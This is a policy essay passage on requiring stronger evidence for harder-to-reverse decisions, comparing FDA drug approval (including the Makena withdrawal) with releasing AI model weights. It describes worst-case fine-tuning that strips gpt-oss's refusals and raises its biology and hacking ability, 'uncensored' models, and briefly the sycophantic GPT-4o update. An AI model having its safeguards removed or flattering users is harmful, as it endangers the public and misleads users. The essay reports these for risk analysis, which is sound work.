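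Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias. They would ask anyone who thinks raising a quantity would be bad whether lowering it would be bad too. Anyone who says yes should explain why the present value is about right. When a quantity can vary widely, few of its values are better than the values just above and below them, so it would be a coincidence if the current value were one of those few.

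In the filter example, the reviewer opposes lowering the score that triggers the filter from 80 to 70. If the reviewer also thinks 90 would be no better, they should explain why 80 is right. One good reason might be that the company tried a range of settings last year and 80 did best, although that would count for less if the users or the model have changed since. Difficulty of switching would also be a good reason, but here switching takes minutes. The reviewer might appeal to risk, but Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from changing it exceed the expected gains.

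Another version of the argument takes switching costs and risk into account. In it, a poison in the water supply slightly damages everyone's brain, and a permanent treatment makes up for the damage. Years later the poison disappears, and people start to become cleverer than they were originally. Hardly anyone would want to poison the water again to prevent this, which suggests the treatment would have been worth having without the poison.

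The equivalent for the filter might be a change in slang that makes dangerous conversations score ten points lower. The company moves the setting to 70 to keep catching the same conversations. When the slang goes out of fashion, the filter is stricter than it was originally. If the company would then keep the setting at 70, it has good reason to tighten the filter today.

Bostrom and Ord designed the test for quantities that can go up or down, so it doesn't fit the deletion of a model's only copy, which has no opposite. They also note that the test is less conclusive for large changes, because the best value is more likely to lie within a wide range. Nor does the test always favour change, since they accept that making everyone four inches taller might not be worth the trouble of replacing clothes and buildings.

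### Who should have to prove what

The burden of proof matters most when the odds are unknown, because neither side can prove its case. It makes more sense to place it on whoever favours the option with the greater permanent loss than on whoever proposes a change. The second rule is simpler, but it assumes that the present state is harmless. Under the first rule, the burden will often fall on the developer who wants to go ahead with a release that nobody can withdraw, though in the filter example it falls on the reviewer who wants to wait.

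The size of the loss has to count as well as its permanence, as it did for the old test logs. Otherwise a company could call almost any pause irreversible, because the lost time can't be recovered. A developer that wants to release a model could cite diseases the model might help cure in the next three months. That might be true, but the developer should have to show that the benefit is realistic and that waiting would lose it, just as its critics should have to show that the danger is realistic. Gollier and Treich warn that interested parties may exploit a lack of evidence, and parties on either side can do this.

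Sometimes both options could do serious and permanent harm. If the tighter filter might drive away people in a crisis, neither the engineer's position nor the reviewer's is obviously safer, and placing the burden of proof on one of them would only hide the fact that the company is guessing. The company would do better to look for an option that does less harm whichever of them is right, such as the helpline, or to try the new setting on some of its users.

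The length of the delay also matters. If a study could settle the question in one week instead of 12, delaying a filter that works would lead to 4 injuries instead of 48. Tightening now would be better only if the chance that the filter works were above 2/6, or 33%, compared with 4% for the longer study. The reviewer could reasonably ask for a week, but would need strong evidence that the filter won't work to ask for three months.

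## How drug regulators match evidence to decisions

Since 1962, drug companies in the United States have had to prove that a product works before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which judges the proof, grants several kinds of permission. Some require much less evidence than others, and the FDA can cancel some much faster than others. Its record therefore shows whether a real regulator requires more evidence for decisions that are harder to reverse, and how reversible its decisions are in practice.

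### Four ways to reach patients

For ordinary approval, a company needs "substantial evidence" that its drug works. FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft of new advice to companies, quotes the legal definition. The evidence must come from well-controlled studies that allow qualified experts to conclude, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug does what its label claims. A well-controlled study usually compares patients who take the drug with similar patients who don't, because some patients would recover without it. The company must also show that the benefits outweigh the risks.

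Accelerated approval is for serious conditions that existing treatments don't handle well. A drug company can rely on an earlier substitute measure, such as whether a cancer drug shrinks tumours, if it is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, such as longer life. The company normally has to run a confirmatory trial afterwards to find out whether the drug provides that benefit.

Emergency use authorisation is available only while a government declaration of an emergency is in force. The FDA must find that the product "may be effective", that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks, and that no adequate approved alternative exists. In 2020, the FDA authorised the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients with COVID-19, then revoked the authorisation 11 weeks later.

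Expanded access gives an unapproved drug to seriously ill patients who have no comparable alternative and can't join a trial. The FDA asks for more evidence as the number of patients grows. For one dying patient, it may require little more than early safety data and a doctor's judgement that the drug is probably no riskier than the disease.

| Route | Evidence of benefit | How the FDA can end it |
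|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approval | Substantial evidence of a benefit to patients, or of an effect on a validated substitute | Notice and the offer of a hearing; the health secretary can suspend a drug at once if it is an imminent hazard |
| Accelerated approval | Substantial evidence of an effect on a measure reasonably likely to predict benefit | A faster procedure, available if the confirmatory trial fails |
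| Emergency authorisation | The product may be effective | Revocation, with no hearing required |
| Expanded access | Potential benefit justifies the potential risk | An order to stop giving the drug |

### One pivotal trial or two

A pivotal trial is the main trial behind a company's application. For decades the FDA usually wanted two, although since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as results for a closely related drug. In February 2026, two senior FDA officials announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one would now be the normal requirement. They acknowledge that 250 in 10,000 useless drugs would pass one trial, while only 6 in 10,000 would pass two. But they argue that a good understanding of how a drug works can now provide much of the assurance a second trial would, and they estimate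 that a pivotal trial costs between $30 million and $150 million.

The new default is not yet settled. AJMC's *Makary to Resign as FDA Commissioner* (2026) reported Makary's departure in May, and in July RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reported that the agency was retreating from some policies he had announced in journal articles. The one-trial policy is backed by more than a journal article, because the FDA published its draft advice in June. Comments on the draft closed on September 22, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. The draft isn't binding, and the law hasn't changed.

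Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a law firm's analysis, suggests that the draft could shift the burden onto the FDA to justify asking for a second trial. This may change practice less than it appears to. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that one had been the most common number of studies supporting a new drug's approval since 2017.

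How much a second trial adds depends on how likely the drug was to work before the first trial. Suppose 1 in 10 drugs that companies test are effective, effective drugs pass a trial 90% of the time, and useless ones pass 2.5% of the time. Out of 1,000 drugs, 90 effective ones and about 22 useless ones would pass a single trial, so about a fifth of the drugs that passed would be useless. If half of the drugs were effective, only about 3% of those that passed would be useless. In its draft, the FDA warns that the usual 2.5% limit may be too loose for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work.

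The figure of 6 in 10,000 also assumes that errors in the two trials are independent. Two trials with the same design can share a flaw, so the FDA considers two trials with different designs potentially more persuasive.

European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001, but only if the results are exceptionally compelling. Clinical Supply Leader reports that leaders of the European Medicines Agency argued in September 2026 against making one trial a "rigid, default position".

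### Severity or reversibility

The FDA says in its draft that it might accept less certainty when a disease is severe or rare, or lacks other treatments. Its four routes resemble the graded version of the proposal, in that those that need the least evidence are also the easiest to end, but the FDA doesn't choose a route by how easily it could reverse the decision. A company with a new hay fever pill couldn't get accelerated approval by promising to withdraw it within a day if a later trial failed.

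The FDA has proposed flexible evidence requirements for some genome edits designed for individual patients, even though these edits permanently change a patient's DNA. A rule based on reversibility would demand unusually strong evidence for them. The FDA proposed this flexibility because the patients' diseases are very rare and few or no other patients could take part in a trial. These patients may die or suffer permanent damage while they wait for treatment.

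In the threshold formula, severe disease and a lack of alternatives raise *G*, the gain from approving a drug that works. Quick withdrawal lowers *L*, the loss from approving one that doesn't. The FDA mostly uses severity and the lack of alternatives to decide which drugs can be approved on weaker evidence, and quick withdrawal to limit the damage if an approval was a mistake.

The European Union's conditional marketing authorisation also depends on severity and unmet need, with exceptions for rare diseases and emergencies. The company must be likely to supply the missing data later, and the benefit of making the drug available immediately must outweigh the risk of not having the data yet. The authorisation lasts a year unless regulators renew it, so the company has to keep applying to keep the drug on the market. An American accelerated approval continues until someone ends it, so delay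 leaves the drug on sale. An AI developer could follow the European approach by giving a risky permission an expiry date.

### Makena

Makena was a weekly hormone injection for pregnant women who had previously given birth prematurely. The FDA gave it accelerated approval on February 3, 2011, after a trial in which women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing and Providing Recommendations* (Witten, 2023) explains that the researchers hadn't designed that trial to show whether the babies were healthier. The FDA therefore required a second trial to find out.

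The second trial enrolled nearly four times as many women and had results by 2019. The drug did not significantly reduce illness and death among babies. It didn't significantly reduce premature births either, which cast doubt on the effect that had justified its approval.

The FDA proposed withdrawing the drug Makena in October 2020, nearly a year after its outside advisers had recommended it (Mezher, 2020, *FDA seeks withdrawal of Makena, generics from market*). The manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days after the proposal. The FDA took ten months to grant the request and another fourteen months to hold the hearing.

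At the hearing, the drug's new owner, Covis, argued that the second trial had enrolled women at lower risk, most of them outside the United States. It pointed to a group of 87 higher-risk women who seemed to have benefited, and offered to limit the label to such women while it studied them further. FDA scientists replied that Covis had picked its group after seeing the results. They had also looked for a benefit in several groups of women and found none.

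The advisers voted 15 to 0 that the second trial had not confirmed a benefit, and 13 to 1, with one abstention, that the evidence did not show that the drug worked. They then voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another trial. The adviser who abstained from the second vote said that nobody had shown the drug to be ineffective. Another adviser agreed that "we just don't know" but voted against the drug because the law requires evidence that a drug works. Although the burden of proof was on Covis, the company could keep selling the drug while the dispute continued.

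The advisers also disagreed about whether leaving Makena on the market would help anyone learn more about it. The patients' representative said that if the drug were on sale, "I would find a way to get it" rather than join a trial and risk getting a placebo. The adviser who had abstained thought withdrawal would discourage women from joining a trial. If the patients' representative was right, approving a drug on weak evidence can make stronger evidence harder to get. A developer that releases an AI feature to everyone could face the same problem, because there would be no comparable group left without the feature.

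The FDA withdrew approval of Makena and its generic versions on April 6, 2023, effective immediately. Axios' *FDA pulls Makena approval, leaves patients without preterm birth treatment* (2023) reported that Covis had offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily but wanted time for patients to finish their 21-week course. The FDA refused this offer. According to Fortune (2023), this was the first time the agency had forced a drug off the market after approving it on promising early data. In earlier cases, manufacturers had given in once they knew an order was coming.

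The order took effect in a day, but the FDA had needed about eight years to learn that the benefit was doubtful and another four to act. During those twelve years, pregnant women took a drug that may have done nothing for them, and no order could undo their exposure. The drug's known risks included blood clots. One study had also linked the hormone to cancer in the children of women who took it, although FDA scientists considered that evidence uncertain. The average harm per patient was probably small. The confirmatory trial ruled out a doubling of deaths before or soon after birth, according to *Safety review of hydroxyprogesterone caproate in women with a history of spontaneous preterm birth*.

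### How long withdrawal takes

Makena was an extreme case, but withdrawals often take years. In 2024, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff studied 46 uses of cancer drugs that had received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017. By 2023, the FDA had converted 29 to ordinary approval, 10 had been withdrawn, and 7 were still waiting for a decision. Only 20 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial. Over the years they studied, the time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6.

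Confirmatory trials are delayed partly because companies have little reason to hurry a trial that could end their sales. In 2022, the health department's inspector general found that 104 of the 278 accelerated approvals granted by the end of 2021 had incomplete confirmatory trials. About a third of those 104 had a trial behind its original schedule.

In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to require a company to start its confirmatory trial before approval, and required companies to report on their progress about every six months. Congress also replaced the formal hearing on withdrawing an approval with a shorter procedure. The company gets an explanation, a meeting with the commissioner or the commissioner's representative, and a chance to appeal in writing. The public can comment, and if outside advisers haven't already considered the matter, the company can ask for them to meet.

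Starting the trial earlier should shorten the detection lag, and the new procedure should shorten the time between a bad result and withdrawal. The law didn't apply to Makena, whose case had already begun. Lawyers writing for JD Supra expected manufacturers to still have plenty of opportunity to respond under the new rules, so withdrawal may still be slow when a company contests it.

### Choosing an error rate

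The 2.5% limit on the chance that a useless drug passes a trial is a convention. In a 2019 paper, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat asked which limit would do the least harm. A looser limit exposes more patients to side effects from drugs that don't work, while a stricter one keeps effective drugs from more patients. They estimated the harm from each kind of mistake using data on death and disability from various diseases in the United States.

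For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they found the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, around ten times the usual one. For prostate cancer, which is much less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. All 25 conditions they studied were among the country's leading causes of death, so the best limit for a mild disease might be lower still.

A simpler calculation shows where such numbers come from. Let *z* be a trial's result in standard errors, which measure how much results vary by chance. Useless drugs average 0 and effective drugs average *d*. If a drug is equally likely to be useless or effective, the likelihood ratio rule from earlier says to approve it when:

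*z* > *d*/2 + ln(*K*)/*d*

*K* is how many times worse it is to approve a useless drug than to reject an effective one. In a trial large enough to catch 90% of effective drugs under the usual 2.5% limit on the chance of approving a useless one, *d* is about 3.24. For a trial of that size, the best limit is about 5% if the two mistakes are equally bad. It rises to 18% if rejecting an effective drug is ten times as bad, and falls to 1% if approving a useless one is ten times as bad. The usual 2.5% is best when approving a useless drug is three times as bad. A regulator that uses 2.5% for every disease therefore acts as though the balance of harms were always about the same.

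The FDA moves partway towards this in its draft by allowing a looser limit in some cases, after weighing the consequences of both mistakes. However, the analysis by Isakov and colleagues treats approval as a single decision. If regulators could quickly detect and withdraw a useless drug, approving one would do less harm and the best limit would be looser. Given what happened with Makena, regulators should be careful about assuming they can withdraw such drugs quickly.

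### Approving a little, or waiting

In 2009, the economist Charles Manski proposed giving drug regulators an option between approving and rejecting a new drug. A company would get a temporary licence to sell a limited amount of the drug while trials continued. The regulator would adjust the limit as results came in, and make a final decision once the trials had measured the outcomes that matter to patients.

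Manski's method for setting the limit doesn't need probabilities. Suppose 50 out of 100 patients survive with the existing treatment, and that all anyone knows about the new drug is that between 40 and 80 would survive with it. If nobody gets the drug, the mistake could cost 30 lives per 100 patients. If everybody gets it, the mistake could cost 10. Giving it to 75% of patients limits the loss to 7.5 in either case. The general formula for the share who should get the drug is:

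(best result − existing result) / (best result − worst result)

The worst-case rule that Gardiner restricted would give the drug to nobody, because 40 is less than 50. Manski's rule compares how much worse each choice could turn out than the better option, so it also counts the lives that could be lost by withholding the drug. One weakness, which it shares with other rules that ignore probabilities, is that a far-fetched estimate of the best result can greatly change the answer. Someone would also have to decide which patients go without the drug.

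Accelerated approval let the company sell as much Makena as doctors would prescribe. With a cap on sales, fewer women would have taken the drug during the eight years before the second trial's results came out, and more would have been available to join the trial.

Karl Claxton and colleagues considered a related choice in 2012 for NICE, the body that decides what treatments the English health service should fund. NICE can fund a treatment while research continues, or fund it only for patients in research. Claxton and colleagues showed that funding it only in research can be right even when the treatment already looks worthwhile on average. Approval may make the research impossible, or commit the health service to costs it can't recover.

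Suppose a hospital is considering a machine that costs £1 million, has a 60% chance of working, and will be obsolete in ten years. The machine produces £200,000 of benefit a year if it works and nothing if it doesn't. Buying it now is worth £200,000 on average. If a trial will show in three years whether it works, waiting and buying only if it does is worth £240,000, even though the hospital loses three years of benefit from a working machine. But if the hospital could rent the machine for £100,000 a year and return it at any time, renting now would be worth £480,000, compared with £420,000 for waiting and then renting if it works. So with the same evidence, the hospital should wait if it has to buy but go ahead now if it can rent, which is what the proposal recommends.

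### Changing an approved product

Companies keep changing how they make their drugs long after approval, and the FDA doesn't require a new trial for each change. It sorts changes by how much they could harm the drug's quality in ways that might affect its safety or effectiveness.

| Category | When the company can sell the changed product | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Major | After FDA approval | Changing the amount of an ingredient |
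| Moderate | 30 days after telling the FDA, unless it objects | Some changes to packaging |
| Moderate, no wait | As soon as the FDA receives notice | Adding a test that makes quality more certain |
| Minor | At once, with a mention in the next annual report | Removing an ingredient used only for colour |

Regulators sort manufacturing changes by their potential consequences. A factory can often return to its old recipe quickly, but changing the recipe still requires approval because patients may take faulty pills before anyone notices the problem.

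The rules for drug labels also make it easier to strengthen a warning than to weaken one. A company with new evidence of a danger can strengthen a warning as soon as it notifies the FDA, but it generally needs approval before weakening one. Both edits take the same effort to reverse, so the rules presumably differ because the FDA worries more about a missing warning than an unnecessary one. An unnecessary warning can still do harm by putting patients off a drug they need.

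AI medical devices raise a harder problem, because their makers may want to retrain them often. In the same 2022 legislation that changed accelerated approval, Congress let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with a device. The maker can then carry out the updates in the plan without a new application for each one. FDA guidance completed in December 2024 says the plan should contain three parts:

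1. A description of the specific changes the maker intends to make.
2. A protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates will reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together, and of how the protocol controls those risks.

The plan for software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans of adults might allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as the new version finds at least 95% of the strokes in a separate set of scans and raises no more false alarms than the old one. The maker couldn't release a version under the plan if it found only 93%. Using the software to look for tumours would fall outside the plan because it changes what the device is for. So would an update that skipped a required test or that the plan didn't describe. For changes outside the plan,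 the maker may need to apply again, and it generally has to do so before rewriting the plan itself.

The FDA judges the maker's method for producing evidence before the evidence exists, so the maker can't lower a pass mark after a disappointing result. The method also needs to work after release. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that only 9.0% of documents for FDA-approved AI devices included a study designed to follow the device's performance once it was in use.

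### Where general AI models differ from drugs

A drug approved today will normally have the same active ingredient in ten years, so the results of a long trial still apply when the trial ends. But OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often that if one version had been tested in a two-year trial, nobody would still have been using that version when the trial ended.

The FDA also approves a drug for a particular condition, at a particular dose. People use a general AI model for tasks such as tax returns, coping with grief and chemistry homework, and doing well on one task may be weak evidence that it will do well on another. Konrad and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI improved consultants' work on many tasks but made them 19 percentage points less likely to solve one difficult management problem. They propose authorising an AI system for a specific use, monitoring it, and setting out in advance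 the grounds for revoking the authorisation. A hospital could do this for software that reads scans. It is much harder for a chat assistant with hundreds of millions of users, because the developer can't list everything they will ask it to do.

Few randomised trials of AI models measure harm. A/B tests are randomised trials, but they usually measure what people like over a few days. A developer could run something closer to a drug trial by giving an update to randomly chosen users and tracking their wellbeing for several months. This wouldn't work for every danger. If someone used a model to attack a power grid, the blackout would affect both groups, including people who never had access to the model. Developers also can't run a trial to count catastrophes.

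AI developers could adopt a change control plan more easily than the FDA's approval routes, because it needs neither a fixed product nor a long trial. But they would have trouble writing one that covers enough possible failures. The maker of a stroke detector can set limits on missed strokes and false alarms, whereas a general model can fail in ways that nobody thought to test. For example, a plan based on OpenAI's launch tests in early 2025 would probably have allowed the sycophantic update to GPT-4o.

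## Publishing model weights

The FDA was slow to withdraw Makena, but it always had the power to do so. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot withdraw them afterward, so if permanence is ever a reason to require stronger evidence, it should be one for publishing weights.

### Why nobody can recall a release

People who download a model's weights can pass them on. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take down its own copy but can't delete the others, and anyone who prefers a faulty version can keep using it after the developer publishes a corrected one.

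A company that hosts its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. It permanently loses these options when it publishes the weights, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The model may still refuse dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, but anyone with the weights can train it not to. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of "uncensored" models that people have deliberately altered to remove refusals. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while retraining a model for a harmless purpose.

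Licences are hard to enforce. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, notes that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited it. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter defending open weights, accepts that the original developer can't control weights once they are published.

### OpenAI's delay and its tests

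OpenAI published the weights of GPT-2 in 2019 and did not publish another language model's weights until 2025. In July 2025, it postponed an upcoming release to run more safety tests. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said one reason for taking more time was that weights cannot be recalled once they are published. OpenAI published the model, gpt-oss, in two sizes on August 5.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tried to make the larger version of gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often those models refused unsafe requests, which shows little about what an attacker could do by retraining them. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of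 dollars, who could train gpt-oss further but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. They then trained one version in biology by having it practise searching the web and study specialist material, including laboratory procedures into which they had inserted mistakes. They trained another version in hacking on 264 puzzles, with tasks such as breaking into a deliberately vulnerable program.

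The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", its label for a dangerous level of capability. In biology, a High model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

The retrained gpt-oss scored one point above o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and below it on the rest. It was generally the strongest of the open models. In outside tests with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model. It scored below o3 in hacking, and none of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained versions did not reach High in either field.

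The study may have understated the danger. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly small training sets and simple tools, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the biology documents OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. However, they didn't retrain the Chinese models, so those models were probably more capable than their scores suggest, which would make gpt-oss look like a bigger advance on them than it was.

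OpenAI also asked three outside reviewers to check the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers considered most urgent, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The reviewers could only advise, so OpenAI still decided whether its own evidence was good enough.

### A higher standard or a different kind of evidence

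One set of questions in the study covered the stages of creating a biological weapon. The model that OpenAI planned to release scored zero because it refused to answer. After retraining, it scored higher than the human experts, who scored about 20%.

A score of zero would be useful evidence for a hosted model, since users would have to get around the refusals and OpenAI could respond if they did. But it is almost useless for published weights, because a dangerous model and a harmless one could both score zero by refusing, which puts the likelihood ratio close to 1. OpenAI therefore needed evidence about what other people could turn the model into.

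In some ways OpenAI also set a higher standard for gpt-oss. In July 2025 it had launched ChatGPT agent, a hosted product that it treated as High in biology, with safeguards around the model. It couldn't put safeguards around other people's copies of gpt-oss, so it tested whether the model could reach High without them. It also tested whether gpt-oss would significantly advance what open models could do in biology, even if it stayed below High. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than in earlier releases because OpenAI could do so little once the weights were published.

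But OpenAI didn't attach a probability to these conclusions, so readers can't tell whether the company was more confident that gpt-oss was safe than it would have been about a hosted model. The graded version of the proposal would require that extra confidence.

### Proof before a release or proof before a ban

The Centre for Future Generations wants to replace one-off decisions like OpenAI's with a system of tiers, in which a model becomes more widely available as its developer provides more evidence that it is safe. Most models could stay open to everyone. If a model exceeded a danger threshold but would be valuable to science, its developer might give the weights only to vetted researchers, much as UK Biobank does with medical data. Other people could experiment with the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Government safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and testing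 methods. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier.

The researcher tier is harder to reverse than it looks, because a single leak makes the weights public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights were soon circulating online. A sandbox avoids this risk as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. For a rule about reversibility, the most important step is therefore giving the weights to anyone else, even people the developer trusts.

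The guest commentary in AI Frontiers argues that governments should permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only when there is confident evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Security firms can also prevent harm by fixing vulnerable software, and suppliers can do so by controlling dangerous materials. Users can inspect and adapt open models and keep confidential data on their own machines, benefits that a hosted service can't easily match. By August 2025, developers had shared over 160,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

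The commentary also claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, which now looks wrong for hacking. In April 2026, two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert (2026), founder of the open-source web publishing system Drupal, accepts that irreversibility is the strongest argument for restricting open models. But he argues that a government needs extraordinary evidence to block a release. Buytaert says it should have clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model was this dangerous, but he thought one eventually would be.

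Suppose "clear evidence" means being 90% sure that a model is dangerous. By the threshold formula, a government that requires this before blocking publication is acting as though blocking a harmless model were nine times as bad as allowing a catastrophic one. That is hard to accept when the catastrophe could kill large numbers of people, especially since a government can lift a ban later but has no way to recall published weights.

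Buytaert's second condition is easier to defend. Suppose the catastrophe would be 100 times as bad as losing the model's benefits. A ban that would prevent all of the harm is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous is above about 1%. If the ban would prevent only 1% of the harm, because people could get similar weights elsewhere, the chance has to be above 50%. The amount of evidence a government needs therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm a ban would prevent.

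The two sides disagree less about testing than about bans. The AI Frontiers commentator would, if necessary, accept mandatory outside evaluations before release. A developer could hold itself to a stricter standard than a government could justify imposing on everyone.

### What governments have required

In February 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comment on the risks and benefits of open weights. *Response to NTIA Request for Comment* (Withers, 2024) was one of the replies. In July, the NTIA reported that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and be ready to act if the evidence changed.

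This was a decision to wait and learn, but developers could keep publishing in the meantime. Monitoring can help a government decide about the next model. If monitoring shows that an already published model is dangerous, the government can warn people and strengthen defences, but it can't withdraw the model.

In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced export controls on the weights of some advanced closed models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that the controls excluded models whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May.

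After an executive order in June 2026, the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Writing for The Wall Street Journal, Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the review covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the review's framework.

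The government reviews models that a company can withdraw and exempts those it can't, which is nearly the opposite of the proposal. The exemption may make little difference while American open models trail closed ones, because few would count as state of the art, but it would matter much more if one caught up. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues for including open models. According to the article, a ban on models that fail the review could work reasonably well because most people get weights through hosting sites or cloud companies that the government can regulate.

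China's government proposed something closer to the graded rule on October 16, 2026. Its draft export controls cover 23 AI technologies. They would apply when a company deploys a model containing restricted technology overseas, but not when foreigners use the model through a website or app, as AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports. The draft thus exempts access that a company can later cut off, though reversibility probably isn't the main reason, since China also wants to keep valuable technology from its rivals. The draft offers simpler licensing for open-source exports and exempts anything already public. Cheung and Wang's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (2026) describes a broader emerging policy that would let developers release basic models freely, require a security review for frontier models, and keep the most sensitive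 ones in China.

### How developers released open models in 2026

Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open models are now Chinese. Moonshot AI launched one of them, Kimi K3, on July 16, 2026 and published its weights about eleven days later, according to theCUBE Research. Until then, Moonshot could still have decided not to publish them. Eleven days of use might expose an obvious fault, but probably not a rare one or one that users had reason to hide.

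AISI planned to test Kimi K3 after its weights were public, when a bad result could no longer stop the release. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a joint British and American government evaluation found the model helped with hacking without objection. It was the best at hacking of the open models the evaluators had tested, but well behind the leading American models.

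AISI had similar results with two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Refusals barely affected its tests, and when DeepSeek's model refused, the testers tried again. The developers evidently didn't make reliable refusals a condition of release. Unreliable refusals matter less here than they would in a hosted model, because attackers could have trained even reliable ones away. The models' abilities matter more. AISI found that they matched those of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025.

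In 2025, OpenAI and Meta moved towards keeping their most capable models closed and publishing the weights of weaker ones. OpenAI published gpt-oss two days before it released GPT-5, a more capable closed model. Meta delayed its largest open model, Llama Behemoth, and suggested that it might keep its most advanced future models closed. A commentator in AI Frontiers fears that this practice will lead to "digital feudalism". But it also lets a company watch how people misuse a hosted model before it publishes weights of similar ability, and keep those weights private if it finds a serious problem.

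### When similar weights are already public

Developers can defend a release by pointing out that similar weights are already available. This is often a good argument for a single release, because nobody can recall the existing weights, and withholding another model with the same abilities would prevent little harm.

In its review of gpt-oss, OpenAI at first compared the model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out partway through, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. They were good enough at biology for OpenAI to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do. This made publishing gpt-oss easier to justify, although the model was no safer than before. Özcan and colleagues call this kind of comparison "a moving target" and note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable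 evaluations.

The argument that a release adds little risk fails if every developer relies on it. Suppose experts could score how dangerous a model is, and agreed that nobody should publish one above 60. The most dangerous public model scores 50, and each developer may publish a model that scores up to 3 points above the current highest. The next four releases could score 53, 56, 59 and 62. Each adds only 3 points, but the fourth exceeds the limit, and nobody can take any of them back. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider the absolute risk. OpenAI did so by testing whether gpt-oss could reach High.

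Developers can make a similar mistake about models that aren't public yet. If two companies each expect the other to publish a dangerous model, both may publish, just as rivals may rush a change that both would rather delay. Even if a rival will publish in six months, withholding a model until then gives people time to fix vulnerable software. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

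Comparing an open model with a closed one can also understate the risk the open model adds. If attackers find a way to misuse o3, OpenAI can block that misuse or withdraw the model, but it can do neither for gpt-oss. Two models with the same score could also attract very different numbers of attackers because one costs less to use. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $12.50 for Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek V4-Pro.

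An absolute limit would stop the gradual rise only if most developers respected it. Once one company has published a model above the limit, others gain little safety by holding back similar ones. Because the leading developers are in the United States and China, an effective limit would probably need both governments' support. Hedlin argues that the two countries would find it easier to agree on standards if both had frontier open models, because each would then accept comparable restrictions.

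## Updates, prompts and scaffolds that can be rolled back

Most changes to an AI system are far easier to undo than a release of weights. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can usually restore last week's version, so the threshold formula seems to require little evidence for such changes. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have publicly explained how changes like these went wrong in 2025 and 2026. Restoring the old version was rarely hard. The damage depended more on how long the company took to notice the fault and what had happened to users by then.

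### The flattering update to GPT-4o

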